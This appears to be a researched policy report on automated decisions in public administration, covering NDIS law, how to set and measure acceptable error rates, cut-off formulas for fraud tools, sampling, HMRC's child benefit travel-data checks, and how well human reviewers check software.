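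The department says this does not automate real discretion, because cases that need judgement still go to a person. But a program sends on only the exceptions that someone foresaw, while an official with discretion can notice that an ordinary-looking case is an exception. Suppose a carer steals from a woman's NDIS budget. If her next claim exceeds what is left, the program can reject it. The law allows extra payment after fraud, and according to the memorandum, a human would make that decision. But the record shows only that too little money is left, so nobody will consider the fraud until she reports it.

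The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns officials that Senate committees check whether a bill would let a system apply fixed criteria to decisions that someone should make on their individual merits. Brennan and colleagues proposed banning automated discretion except for decisions clearly in the person's favour, but Parliament did not adopt the proposal. Their rule would have let the program approve the equipment and sent refusals to an official. This seems the better division, since a mistaken approval costs the agency a little money and a mistaken refusal can leave someone without care.

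### Who can correct the computer

If a program gets a case wrong, the chief executive can replace the result with her own decision and backdate it to the day of the mistake. She cannot delegate this power. The department presents the rule as a way to keep responsibility at the top. Brennan and colleagues object that it creates a bottleneck and prevents ordinary staff from correcting obvious mistakes. They add that the chief executive has no duty to consider a request. If the agency wrongly rejected only one claim in a thousand, she would have about 660 mistakes a day to correct.

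The usual review rights are essential. The law treats the computer's decision as the chief executive's own, so a participant has the same rights to review as she would against a human decision. Brennan and colleagues worried that the chief executive could not review decisions the law treats as her own. The revised memorandum describes a clause that allows her to review them.

The law is weaker on breaches of the new rules. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what a human could lawfully do, and any notice the agency already has to send must also state that a computer made the decision. Breaching either duty doesn't invalidate the decision. The department says that uncertainty over thousands of daily payments would disrupt people's support. A participant therefore cannot win simply by showing that the agency never tested its software, and must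 show what was wrong with the decision in their own case.

*Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) summarises amendments that gave participants better protection over debts. The agency must tell a person that a debt exists and why. The person has 28 days to respond, and the agency must then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. Participants must keep records for three years but can offer other evidence if they lack a record in the right format. Robodebt left people to disprove the debt, whereas the NDIS agency must give its reasons first. A short or vague reason might satisfy the rule, however, without helping the person respond.

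Under the changes described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the agency must publish its instructions for discretionary decisions seven days before the chief executive makes them final. A disability organisation could notice a bad rule in that week but would have little time to get it changed. An independent review in 2029 must examine how the changes have affected people's rights to review and appeal.

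New support plans, which begin in April 2027, may matter more than payment claims. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that staff will not be able to change a plan produced by a computerised assessment and can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The tribunal can now change a plan itself, but on their reading of the proposed rules, it could only order another assessment. If the final rules take that form, a person who wins an appeal could be reassessed with the same tool.

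### What the rules leave out

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Official before the decision | Challenge afterwards | Nearest thing to an error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force; guidance in draft | Not required for most decisions | Human intervention and a right to contest | None |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force; amendments proposed | Required unless an exception applies | Human intervention under most exceptions | None |
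| EU AI Act | In force; Commission proposed delaying high-risk duties | Human oversight of the system | Right to an explanation | Maker declares accuracy |
| Finland's Administrative Procedure Act | In force | Required where a case needs judgement | Free reconsideration by an official | None |
| Canada's directive | In force for federal departments | Required at Levels III and IV | Department must explain the options | Testing and monitoring |
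| US memo M-25-21 | Issued April 2025; federal agencies only | Human oversight, unless waived | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Testing and monitoring |
| Australia's NDIS law | Passed August 2026 | Required outside listed circumstances | Existing review rights | Annual report on kinds of mistake |
| Chaney's bill | Introduced September 2026 | Override for high-risk decisions | Right to review | Audits by the Ombudsman |

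The laws fill much of the gap the plans leave on appeals. Their rules on human review are uneven, since Canada requires a person to make the most serious decisions while Britain mostly leaves claimants to request human review. The laws add very little on errors, so an agency can comply with every British safeguard and still make many mistakes.

SNAP, the US food benefit, has had a statutory error threshold for years, and a family that a state wrongly refuses can still appeal. Lawmakers may still hesitate to put an error limit in a statute because every claimant is entitled to a correct decision, and a limit of 3% could look like permission to get 3% of cases wrong.

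Under Australia's NDIS law, the agency's annual report must list the kinds of automated decision that the chief executive found to be wrong, but it need not state how many there were. So it could list "claims rejected for exceeding the budget" whether there were three such mistakes or 30,000. The chief executive may include further information, so she could publish the number without any new law. The law also lets the minister specify reasonable steps that the chief executive must take to keep the computer programs lawful. Those steps could include checking a random sample of rejected claims every month and stopping the program if too many of the rejections turn out to be wrong.

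## How an acceptable error rate is set and measured

A monthly check of rejected claims is useful only if somebody has decided what counts as a mistake, how many claims to check and how many mistakes should stop the program. The same system can look safe or dangerous depending on those choices.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A system that met the 97% accuracy target of Ilves and colleagues would make 30,000 mistakes per million claims, and these could affect very different people. Suppose 900,000 of the applicants are entitled to the benefit and 100,000 are not. With the same 97% accuracy, the system could refuse one in 30 entitled applicants if every mistake were a refusal, or pay 30% of those not entitled if every mistake were a payment.

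The figure is even less informative about rare problems such as fraud. Suppose 2% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a tool catches 90% of the fraud but flags 5% of honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags, or about 27%, are correct. An official who opens a flagged file will therefore usually find an honest claimant, even though the supplier can truthfully say that the tool catches nine frauds in ten. The tool's overall accuracy is 94.9%, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 98%, because 98% of the claims are honest.

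The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of claims that are fraudulent, c is the share of fraud the tool catches and f is the share of honest people it flags. The result depends heavily on b. If 20% of the claims were fraudulent, 82% of the same tool's flags would be right. If only 0.5% were, the share would fall to about 8%. So a tool that did well on a pile of suspicious files may do badly when an agency runs it on everyone, without any change in the software.

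To be judged fairly, an agency has to publish wrongful refusals as a share of the people who were entitled to a payment, and wrongful payments as a share of those who were not. For a fraud tool, it should also publish the share of flags that proved correct, because officials need that figure to decide how much to trust a flag.

### Choosing the cut-off

If a fraud tool's score is a probability, decision theory offers a way to choose the cut-off at which the agency acts. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false positive (flagging an honest person) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (missing a fraud). Assume that correct outcomes cost nothing. Flagging the claim does harm only if the person is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater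 than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed fraud costs £800 and a wrongly stopped payment costs £200 in staff time to put right. The agency should then stop payments when the probability of fraud exceeds 20%. If the cost of a wrongly stopped payment also includes the harm to the family, such as missed rent and borrowing, and comes to £3,200, the cut-off rises to 80%, even though the software and the claims are the same.

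Calculation alone cannot settle the choice between £200 and £3,200. An agency pays for its own staff and answers to ministers for money lost to fraud, but the family bears most of the harm of a wrongly stopped payment, so an agency left to decide alone is likely to set C_FP too low. Voters and parties disagree about how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful refusal, so ministers and parliaments should decide. In practice, the decision often falls to whoever configures the tool.

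The law already sets cut-offs of this kind. Civil courts in England decide on the balance of probabilities, which corresponds to a cut-off of 50% and treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The jurist William Blackstone held that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes a false positive ten times as bad as a false negative and puts the cut-off at 10/11, or 91%. The Dutch officials assumed that 80% of the parents under investigation were fraudulent. On that assumption, they could have justified treating them all as fraudsters only if ruining an honest family was less than four times as bad as missing a dishonest one.

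The right cut-off also depends on what the agency does with a flagged case. A phone call to ask about a missing payslip takes an honest claimant a few minutes, so a 5% probability may be reason enough to make it. Stopping her payments requires a much higher probability. Agencies that use a single cut-off for both will either miss easy checks or wrongly stop too many people's payments.

A good objection to using the formula for refusals at all is that claimants are entitled to a decision on their own circumstances, even if 85% of people with the same pattern of claims have committed fraud. Saving money on other people's claims does not make up for a wrong refusal. The usual reply is that officials have always decided on uncertain evidence, which is true, but their evidence is normally about the individual claimant. The formula is much easier to justify when it is used to select whom to check.

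It also works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. An agency can test this by taking all the claims that scored around 30% and checking what share turned out to be fraudulent. If only 10% were, the tool is overstating the risk and any cut-off based on its scores will be too low.

### How many cases to check

If an agency checks n randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, its true error rate may still be above zero, with an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.

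To show that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, an agency needs to check about 3,000 cases and find no mistakes. If it finds one mistake, it needs about 4,750 cases, and if it finds two, about 6,300. Checking 100 cases and finding no mistakes shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

When a caseload is large, its size hardly affects how many cases need checking. A sample of 3,000 supports the same conclusion about ten million claims as about one million, so large agencies need to check only a small share of their claims. If each check takes two hours, 3,000 checks take 6,000 hours, or about four people's work for a year. A small town that issues only 500 building permits a year would do better to check every one.

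The calculation assumes that the agency chose the cases at random from all its decisions. Complaints and appeals cannot replace that sample, because many people never contest a wrong decision. The checkers must also compare each decision with the law and the person's real circumstances, not with the system's own data.

The Australian National Audit Office, which audits public spending, describes an error that sample reviews missed. When some people moved to the age pension from another benefit, the computer system of Services Australia, the agency that pays it, left their superannuation (private pension savings) out of the means test. The problem probably began with a software release in June 2010. The agency thought it had fixed the fault in 2019, formally traced it to the system in 2021 and repaired it in December 2022. It then counted 175,032 affected pensioners and put the potential overpayments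 at A$37 million. The agency had reviewed a sample of pension cases every year throughout but identified none of these overpayments.

Size is part of the explanation, because A$37 million over more than a decade is only about 2% of the incorrect pension payments the auditors reported for 2023-24 alone. The agency's own review also found that the agency had trained staff to trust the system's calculations, taught them little about calculating a pension by hand and not independently checked the calculations at scale. A random sample measures the overall error rate well but often misses rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 harms 100 people in a caseload of a million, and a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including none of those cases. Deliberately testing unusual cases before and after each software change is a better way to catch such faults.

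### Sampling by group and deciding when to stop

A high average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority. If a system is right for 98% of 900,000 claimants and for 88% of the other 100,000, its overall accuracy is still 97%. The smaller group might be people with irregular incomes or documents in another language. To detect such a difference, the agency has to check enough cases from each group. A group that makes up 2% of claimants will contribute about 60 cases to a random sample of 3,000, and even if none of the 60 contains an error, the group's true error rate could still be as high as 5%.

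A random sample of all decisions may contain too few refusals to estimate reliably how often they are wrong. If the system refuses one claim in 20, a sample of 300 decisions will contain about 15 refusals. An agency that worries most about wrongful refusals should draw a separate sample of refusals, and weight the results when it calculates the overall error rate.

Checking has to continue after launch because the claimants, the rules and the software all change, and the agency needs a rule for interpreting the results. Suppose it will tolerate a 1% error rate in refusals and checks 300 refusals every month. If the true rate is exactly 1%, it should expect three mistakes a month, but by chance it will sometimes find one and sometimes five. If it switches the system off whenever it finds seven or more, it will switch off a system at the tolerated rate in about 3% of months. If the true rate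 rises to 3%, the same rule has about an 80% chance of stopping the system within one month and about a 96% chance within two.

A lower switch-off level would catch a failing system sooner but stop a sound one more often. The agency has to decide who should bear the risk when the error rate is uncertain. At launch, the supplier should have to show that the error rate is below the limit, which takes a large sample. Once the system is running, a smaller monthly sample can be enough to detect a problem. If an agency uses only the monthly rule from the first day, it assumes an untested system is sound until a sample suggests otherwise, and claimants bear the risk.

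Setting an error rate at which a system must be switched off also requires someone with the authority to do so and staff who can take over the work. Michigan's unemployment agency had replaced laid-off staff with its MiDAS software, so stopping the software would have left it far short of people to do the work. An agency that cuts the whole team after automating a service makes its error limit very hard to enforce.

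### Limits that administrations already use

No administration described here has a published rule for switching off a decision system when its error rate reaches a set level, but several have for years measured their payment errors against a fixed figure.

The American food benefit SNAP has the toughest consequences for errors. Its national payment error rate was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024, according to USDA (2025), and 10.62% in 2025. The 2025 rate means about $10.1 billion in wrong payments, as USDA counts them. Overpayments and underpayments both add to the rate, according to the trade news site Grocery Dive, so a state cannot offset one with the other. Only nine states had rates low enough to avoid paying a share of benefits, and the lowest, South Dakota's, was about 2.5%, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026).

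The penalty starts at an error rate of 6%. A state that pays out $2 billion a year in benefits would owe nothing at 5.9% and $100 million at 6.1%. Since the rate comes from a sample, chance could push a state over the threshold. The law partly allows for this by letting states choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates for the first year of payments. The association of the state agencies that run the programme warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly (APHSA, 2026). Its members have money at stake, but the warning is reasonable.

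Britain measures errors carefully but attaches hardly any consequence to them. Benefit overpayments fell to 3.2% of spending in 2025-26, or £9.9 billion, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of the department's letter to Parliament. The Universal Credit rate was 8.5%, down from a peak of 14.7% in 2021-22. The goal of 2.8% by 2028-29 covers only overpayments, so the department could reach it while underpaying more people.

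The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* explains that the department samples five or six benefits each year and usually carries forward the last measured rate for the others, or borrows the rate of a similar benefit. This is reasonable when the way claims are decided is stable. But if the department automated a benefit that was not due for testing, the published error rate could stay the same for years even if the software changed the actual rate.

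Britain's auditor can respond formally to high levels of fraud and error by qualifying its opinion on a department's accounts. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that fraud and error were again high enough for a qualified opinion, which means that too much of the spending did not comply with the law. The accounts have drawn the same objection for at least 37 years, so the warning has become routine and has not fixed the problem.

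Australia aims to pay 97% of age pension money correctly. The result for 2023-24 was 96.97%, and the auditors recorded the target as missed. The Department of Social Services pointed out that the sample of 3,311 pensioners put the true figure between 96.52% and 97.42%, so nobody can tell whether the target was met. The same is true of 2021-22, when the result was exactly 97% and the auditors recorded the target as met.

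The error rate in the same sample is much higher when it counts people instead of money. Services Australia had paid the wrong amount to 953 of the 3,311 people, or nearly 29%, and about 12% of the sample received too little. Most of the errors must have been small, since payments were 97% accurate by value, but a pensioner who is short a few dollars every fortnight may still consider her pension inaccurate.

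Services Australia also reports on the "administrative correctness" of all the payments it makes, with a target of 98%. It reached 98.1% in 2024-25, up from 97.8% the year before, according to the Department of Finance's *Audit report of the 2024–25 annual performance statements* (2025). The agency classes a target as "substantially achieved" if it reaches at least 90% of the target figure, which for correctness would be 88.2%. It could therefore pay almost one customer in eight incorrectly and still report the target as substantially achieved.

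The auditor found an earlier version of the measure biased because it left out most incorrect payments, and Services Australia rejected the recommendations to change its reporting, according to Government News' *Service Australia rejects auditor's anti-bias recommendations*. The agency updated its method in 2023-24 and warns that the newer results cannot be compared with the older ones.

Denmark applies a margin of error to individual cases. It values homes for tax largely by statistical model, and an appeal body changes a valuation only if it finds that the figure should change by more than 20%. A house valued at 3 million kroner keeps that valuation even if the appeal body would have put it at 2.6 million. The margin exists because two competent valuers can disagree. To compensate, owners pay tax on 80% of the valuation, so this owner pays on 2.4 million, less than the house is worth. But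 a neighbour whose identical house the model correctly valued at 2.6 million pays on 2.08 million. A margin like this is defensible for an estimate of market value but would make no sense for a benefit with an exact legal amount.

| Measure | Limit or target | Latest result | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP payment errors | 6% of benefits | 10.62% (2025) | Correction plan; from October 2027, most states pay part of the benefit costs |
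| British benefit overpayments | 2.8% by 2028-29 | 3.2% (2025-26) | No automatic consequence |
| Australian age pension accuracy | 97% of spending | 96.97% (2023-24) | Reported as missed |
| Services Australia correctness | 98% | 98.1% (2024-25) | Reported as missed or "substantially achieved" |
| Danish property valuations | 20% per valuation | Not a rate | Appeal body corrects the valuation |

Only SNAP's 6% figure is an error tolerance, and it covers the whole programme, including mistakes by claimants and caseworkers as well as by software. A state could therefore introduce a faulty tool and stay below 6% if its other errors fell. Holding a particular system to a limit requires measuring that system separately, as two British departments recently tried to do.

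### Measuring AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office tested its asylum summary tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The department chose the two test offices because they were available, so they may not be typical.

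Specialists found 9% of the summaries faulty. If they removed these before the 334 cases were logged, they had examined about 367, and the true share of faulty summaries is probably between 6% and 12%. The evaluation calls 9% "a small proportion", but whether it is small depends on what the department was prepared to accept. The evaluation gives no limit fixed in advance, and the tool would have failed if the limit had been 5%.

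The 9% is the rate of faulty summaries and cannot be converted into a rate of wrong decisions. A caseworker who reads the transcript can correct a bad summary, and an accurate summary can still lead to a bad decision if it gives too much weight to one answer. Decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool, but the trial was too small for this to show much. Even if reviewers had checked every logged case, and one decision in ten was faulty without the tool, a difference of up to about seven percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance, so the tool could have made decisions noticeably worse without the trial detecting it.

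The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, or about six of the 26 people who answered the survey. The department left out the second-phase survey because only six people had replied.

*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, raises the question of how the faulty summaries were distributed by nationality and language. The published evaluation has no such breakdown. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality and acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. A language model would probably struggle with interviews conducted through an interpreter in a less common language, and a trial of this size would include only a few interviews in each such language. The Home Office recommended continuous monitoring in any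 wider rollout, but that monitoring would have to count errors by nationality and language to answer the question.

### Child benefit and travel data

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents can lose the benefit if they move abroad, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2024 it began comparing its records with the Home Office's data on air travel. The National Audit Office report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what followed. HMRC told the auditors that staff made the decisions, which would make them assisted decisions.

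For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have left the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC knew the data had gaps. The data recorded passengers' intentions, so a parent who cancelled a flight could appear to have left. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry could seem never to have returned. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the person was still working in Britain. HMRC dropped the cases with such evidence, suspended payments to the rest and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

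The results show that a low error rate can still produce many wrong matches when ineligibility is rare. The travel data wrongly flagged about 1% of the eligible families in the sample. But only about 1% of families turned out to be ineligible, so 46% of the matches HMRC investigated were wrong. The payroll check removed a good part of these errors before any payments stopped.

HMRC then changed the process for the wider rollout, which began in August 2025. The planned compliance staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. It thought the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office's search covered five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Travellers to European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Operational staff and analysts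 had agreed the changes to the check and the letter at a workshop, without formally assessing the risks.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
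| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Suspended, then found eligible or cleared | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |

On the auditors' like-for-like measure, the share of matches that were ineligible fell from 54% to 38%. Moving the payroll check explains only part of the difference. If HMRC had applied the check first, it would have suspended 18,467 families, of whom about 49% would have been ineligible, against 61% in the pilot. HMRC attributes this gap to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some ineligible families may therefore have kept the benefit. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may still have been eligible but had moved house.

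HMRC's count of wrongly suspended families changed by thousands from one report to the next. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that more than 3,600 families had had their payments restored. By January the figure was 17,000, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. In March, HMRC corrected recording errors and reported 13,700 eligible families and 9,600 ineligible ones, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). With such an unstable count, HMRC could not have applied a switch-off level reliably, even if it had set one.

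HMRC could have seen the problem early without a perfect count. It opened only about 2,000 enquiries before it began to scale up in mid-September. If staff had checked a random 200 of those against payroll records, and the early cases resembled the later ones, they would have found around 44 people with evidence of a job in Britain. Instead, HMRC relied mainly on calls and complaints. It noticed the problem in mid-October, opened more than 5,000 further enquiries in the week of 20 October, and stopped at the end of the month.

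HMRC had expected to suspend some eligible families and judged that this would be a "small additional administrational burden" for them. Since HMRC could have asked for evidence before stopping the money, as it now does, not suspending an ineligible family immediately would have cost roughly one more month of benefit, or about £117 for a family with one child at 2026-27 rates. With 14,156 families wrongly suspended and 9,010 rightly, the cut-off formula implies that suspending first was worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension did less than about £75 of harm. Families eventually got the missing money back, and a suspension may have prompted some people to reply sooner. But a parent who had to borrow for food or spend a day collecting bank statements and a doctor's letter could easily have lost more than that.

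The total gain was also small. A month's benefit for 9,010 ineligible families comes to about £1 million if each has one child, or £1.8 million if each has two. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, so it could have given everyone a month to respond and still kept nearly all of that. It had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year. The business case, which forecast £14 for every pound spent, was based on the pilot, which took place before HMRC moved the payroll check.

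When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before any suspension, restored the payroll check at the start of the process and added ferry and rail journeys to the data. It opened only 50 enquiries a week, later 100, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. Six weeks at 50 enquiries a week produce 300 cases, enough to estimate the share of wrongly flagged families to within about six percentage points. A new working group uses the results to decide whether to expand the exercise. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC also state how much risk it is willing to accept in such exercises, so that staff can apply it consistently. Here, HMRC would need to state the share of eligible families among those flagged at which the group must stop opening enquiries.

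## Human review before a decision takes effect

When HMRC restarted its child benefit checks in 2026, staff opened no more than 100 enquiries a week, so a separate team could look at how they had handled every case. An agency that decides a million claims a year has to choose which ones a person will review and what the reviewer can do about a wrong result.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of firms using AI said they checked its output, 67% said they checked it significantly, and only 2% reported no oversight. These answers are self-reported, and the ICO gives no figure for how many mistakes the checks caught.

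### What a reviewer needs

Whether a review catches mistakes depends on which cases reach the reviewer, what she can see, how long she has, whether she can change the result, and whether anyone monitors how often she does.

A reviewer who sees only the result and the data behind it can notice an error in the calculation but not in the data. If a tax file shows that a claimant earned £900 last month when she earned nothing, a refusal of benefits will look correct. The reviewer would have to open the payslips or phone the claimant to find the mistake, so the most useful reviews draw on information that the software did not have. These reviews take time. Five minutes is enough to compare a summary with one short letter, but not to read the transcript of an asylum interview.

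Officials need software that lets them override a decision, as well as the legal power to do so. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires job seekers to complete set activities to keep their benefits. In 2022 Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody updated the computer system to match, and for more than two years it wrongly stopped people's payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* cites the Robodebt Royal Commission's finding that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

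An agency also needs to know how often reviewers overrule the system. A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers are not reading the files. If 3% of the system's results in a random sample are wrong and reviewers change only 0.1% of results, they are catching at most one mistake in 30. The agency can test reviewers by planting files with known mistakes in their queue. If they catch 100 of 200 planted mistakes, the agency can estimate that they catch about half, give or take seven percentage points.

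### Four ways to choose the cases

A system that meets the 97% accuracy target gets 30,000 of a million decisions wrong. Suppose 900,000 of the applicants are entitled to the benefit, and the errors are 20,000 wrongful refusals and 10,000 wrongful payments. The system then refuses 110,000 people, 18% of them wrongly.

Reviewing all one million cases at five minutes each takes about 83,000 hours, the work of some 52 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year. If they catch half the mistakes, 15,000 remain. The table compares this with three designs that need fewer staff hours. It assumes that five-minute reviews always catch half of the mistakes in the cases reviewed, and that the 100,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores contain 60% of all the system's mistakes. It also assumes that experienced assessors spend two hours on each case in the random sample and find every mistake.

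| Cases reviewed | Number | Full-time staff | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000,000 | 52 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Refusals only | 110,000 | 6 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cases the system is least sure about | 100,000 | 5 | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| Random sample | 3,000 | 4 | 90 | 29,910 |

The table leaves out the mistakes that reviewers make. If they review every case and wrongly change 1% of the 970,000 correct decisions, they add 9,700 mistakes, bringing the total to 24,700. If they review only refusals, the same error rate adds 900 mistakes, bringing the total to 20,900. So the agency could end up with fewer mistakes by reviewing only refusals, with about a ninth of the staff.

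Reviewers also have trouble staying attentive when mistakes are rare. At a 3% error rate, a reviewer who reads 12 files an hour will see a wrong one about every two and three-quarter hours. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same is true of benefit files, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the mistakes as the software improves.

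Checking only refusals misses every wrongful payment. It also misses awards that are too small, because a claim underpaid by £30 a week still counts as an approval. An agency can catch low awards by sending reviewers any result that gives people less than they asked for, much as Finnish law does for reconsideration. With the time saved by not checking every decision, the same 52 people could spend 45 minutes on each refusal, long enough to phone the applicant.

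When reviewers get only the cases that the system flags as doubtful, they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. In the example, there are 12,000 of these among the 900,000 cases that the system decides alone. A language model might mistake a yearly salary in an employer's letter for a monthly one, and it might not flag the case because every digit is legible. A program that applies fixed rules, such as Robodebt's averaging, usually has no measure of doubt at all.

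Reviewing a random sample corrects very few decisions, but it is the only one of the four designs that can measure the errors the others miss. Assessors have to review the sample slowly, because if they spent five minutes on each case and caught half the mistakes, they would report an error rate of 1.5% when the true rate was 3%. Reviewing all refusals and a sample of everything else would take about ten people, and the sample would also reveal mistakes the system made with high confidence.

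### How well people check software

Judging by recent experiments, the assumption that reviewers catch half the mistakes is optimistic. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used an ordinary one that gave discriminatory advice. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

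Training may not solve this. In a smaller trial in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors could consult a language model's recommendation on each case, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

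Neither study tested public officials, but *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, a 2023 article by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, did. It describes three experiments in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that other evidence contradicted, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither the public nor the civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert. This is only limited reassurance, because people may still trust both too much.

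In the experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not do this. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, their alertness could fade.

Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system, and reported in 2023 that the officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their own judgement. Explaining the advice made no difference. Reviewers like these are useful when the software's mistakes surprise them, but much less so when the software has learned from old files decided by similar officials, because they will tend to approve mistakes they would have made themselves.

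People can also improve on software. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, and for a time a technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records.

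Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in American child protection (*Better Together?*). Children whose cases went to teams with access to the score had roughly 30% fewer hospital visits for injuries. The teams' notes suggest that having the score let them spend more of the discussion on details of the allegation that the software did not use, and they did not simply follow the score. The trial compared teams with and without the tool, so it does not directly test what the software would have achieved alone.

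Software can also decide how much review a case gets, as it did in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial's AI group, software scored the scans, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. This group had 29% more cancers detected, with 44% less reading work and about the same rate of false alarms. A 2026 follow-up analysis counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which would include those the software had wrongly scored as low risk, and found slightly fewer in the AI group. Hospitals learn about missed cancers when patients come back ill, but a benefits office may never hear again from someone it wrongly refused, so it has to check for such errors itself.

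A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In tasks where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. Human review is therefore most likely to help where the reviewer has knowledge that the software lacks, and to do harm where she overrules a system that is more accurate than she is.

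### The aged care tool that staff could not override

Australia's home care programme for older people, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025 with almost the opposite arrangement, in which staff were well informed but had no power. A trained assessor interviews the older person, by phone in about 24% of cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool's algorithm, which ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as rules-based, sets the person's level of funding. A separate algorithm sets their priority for receiving it.

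Assessing a person with complex needs can take up to three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*, so the assessor knows far more about the person than an official with five minutes and a summary. But the law forbids assessors to change the algorithm's classification, and the algorithm ignores their free-text notes, which they use only to draw up a support plan afterwards.

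At a Senate hearing in April 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessor was. Julia Atkinson, an official at the health department, called the role "a point of check and balance within the assessment". She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. This checks only the inputs, so it would not catch a case where the answers are right but the algorithm produces too little care. The department could not tell the senators how often assessors had challenged a result.

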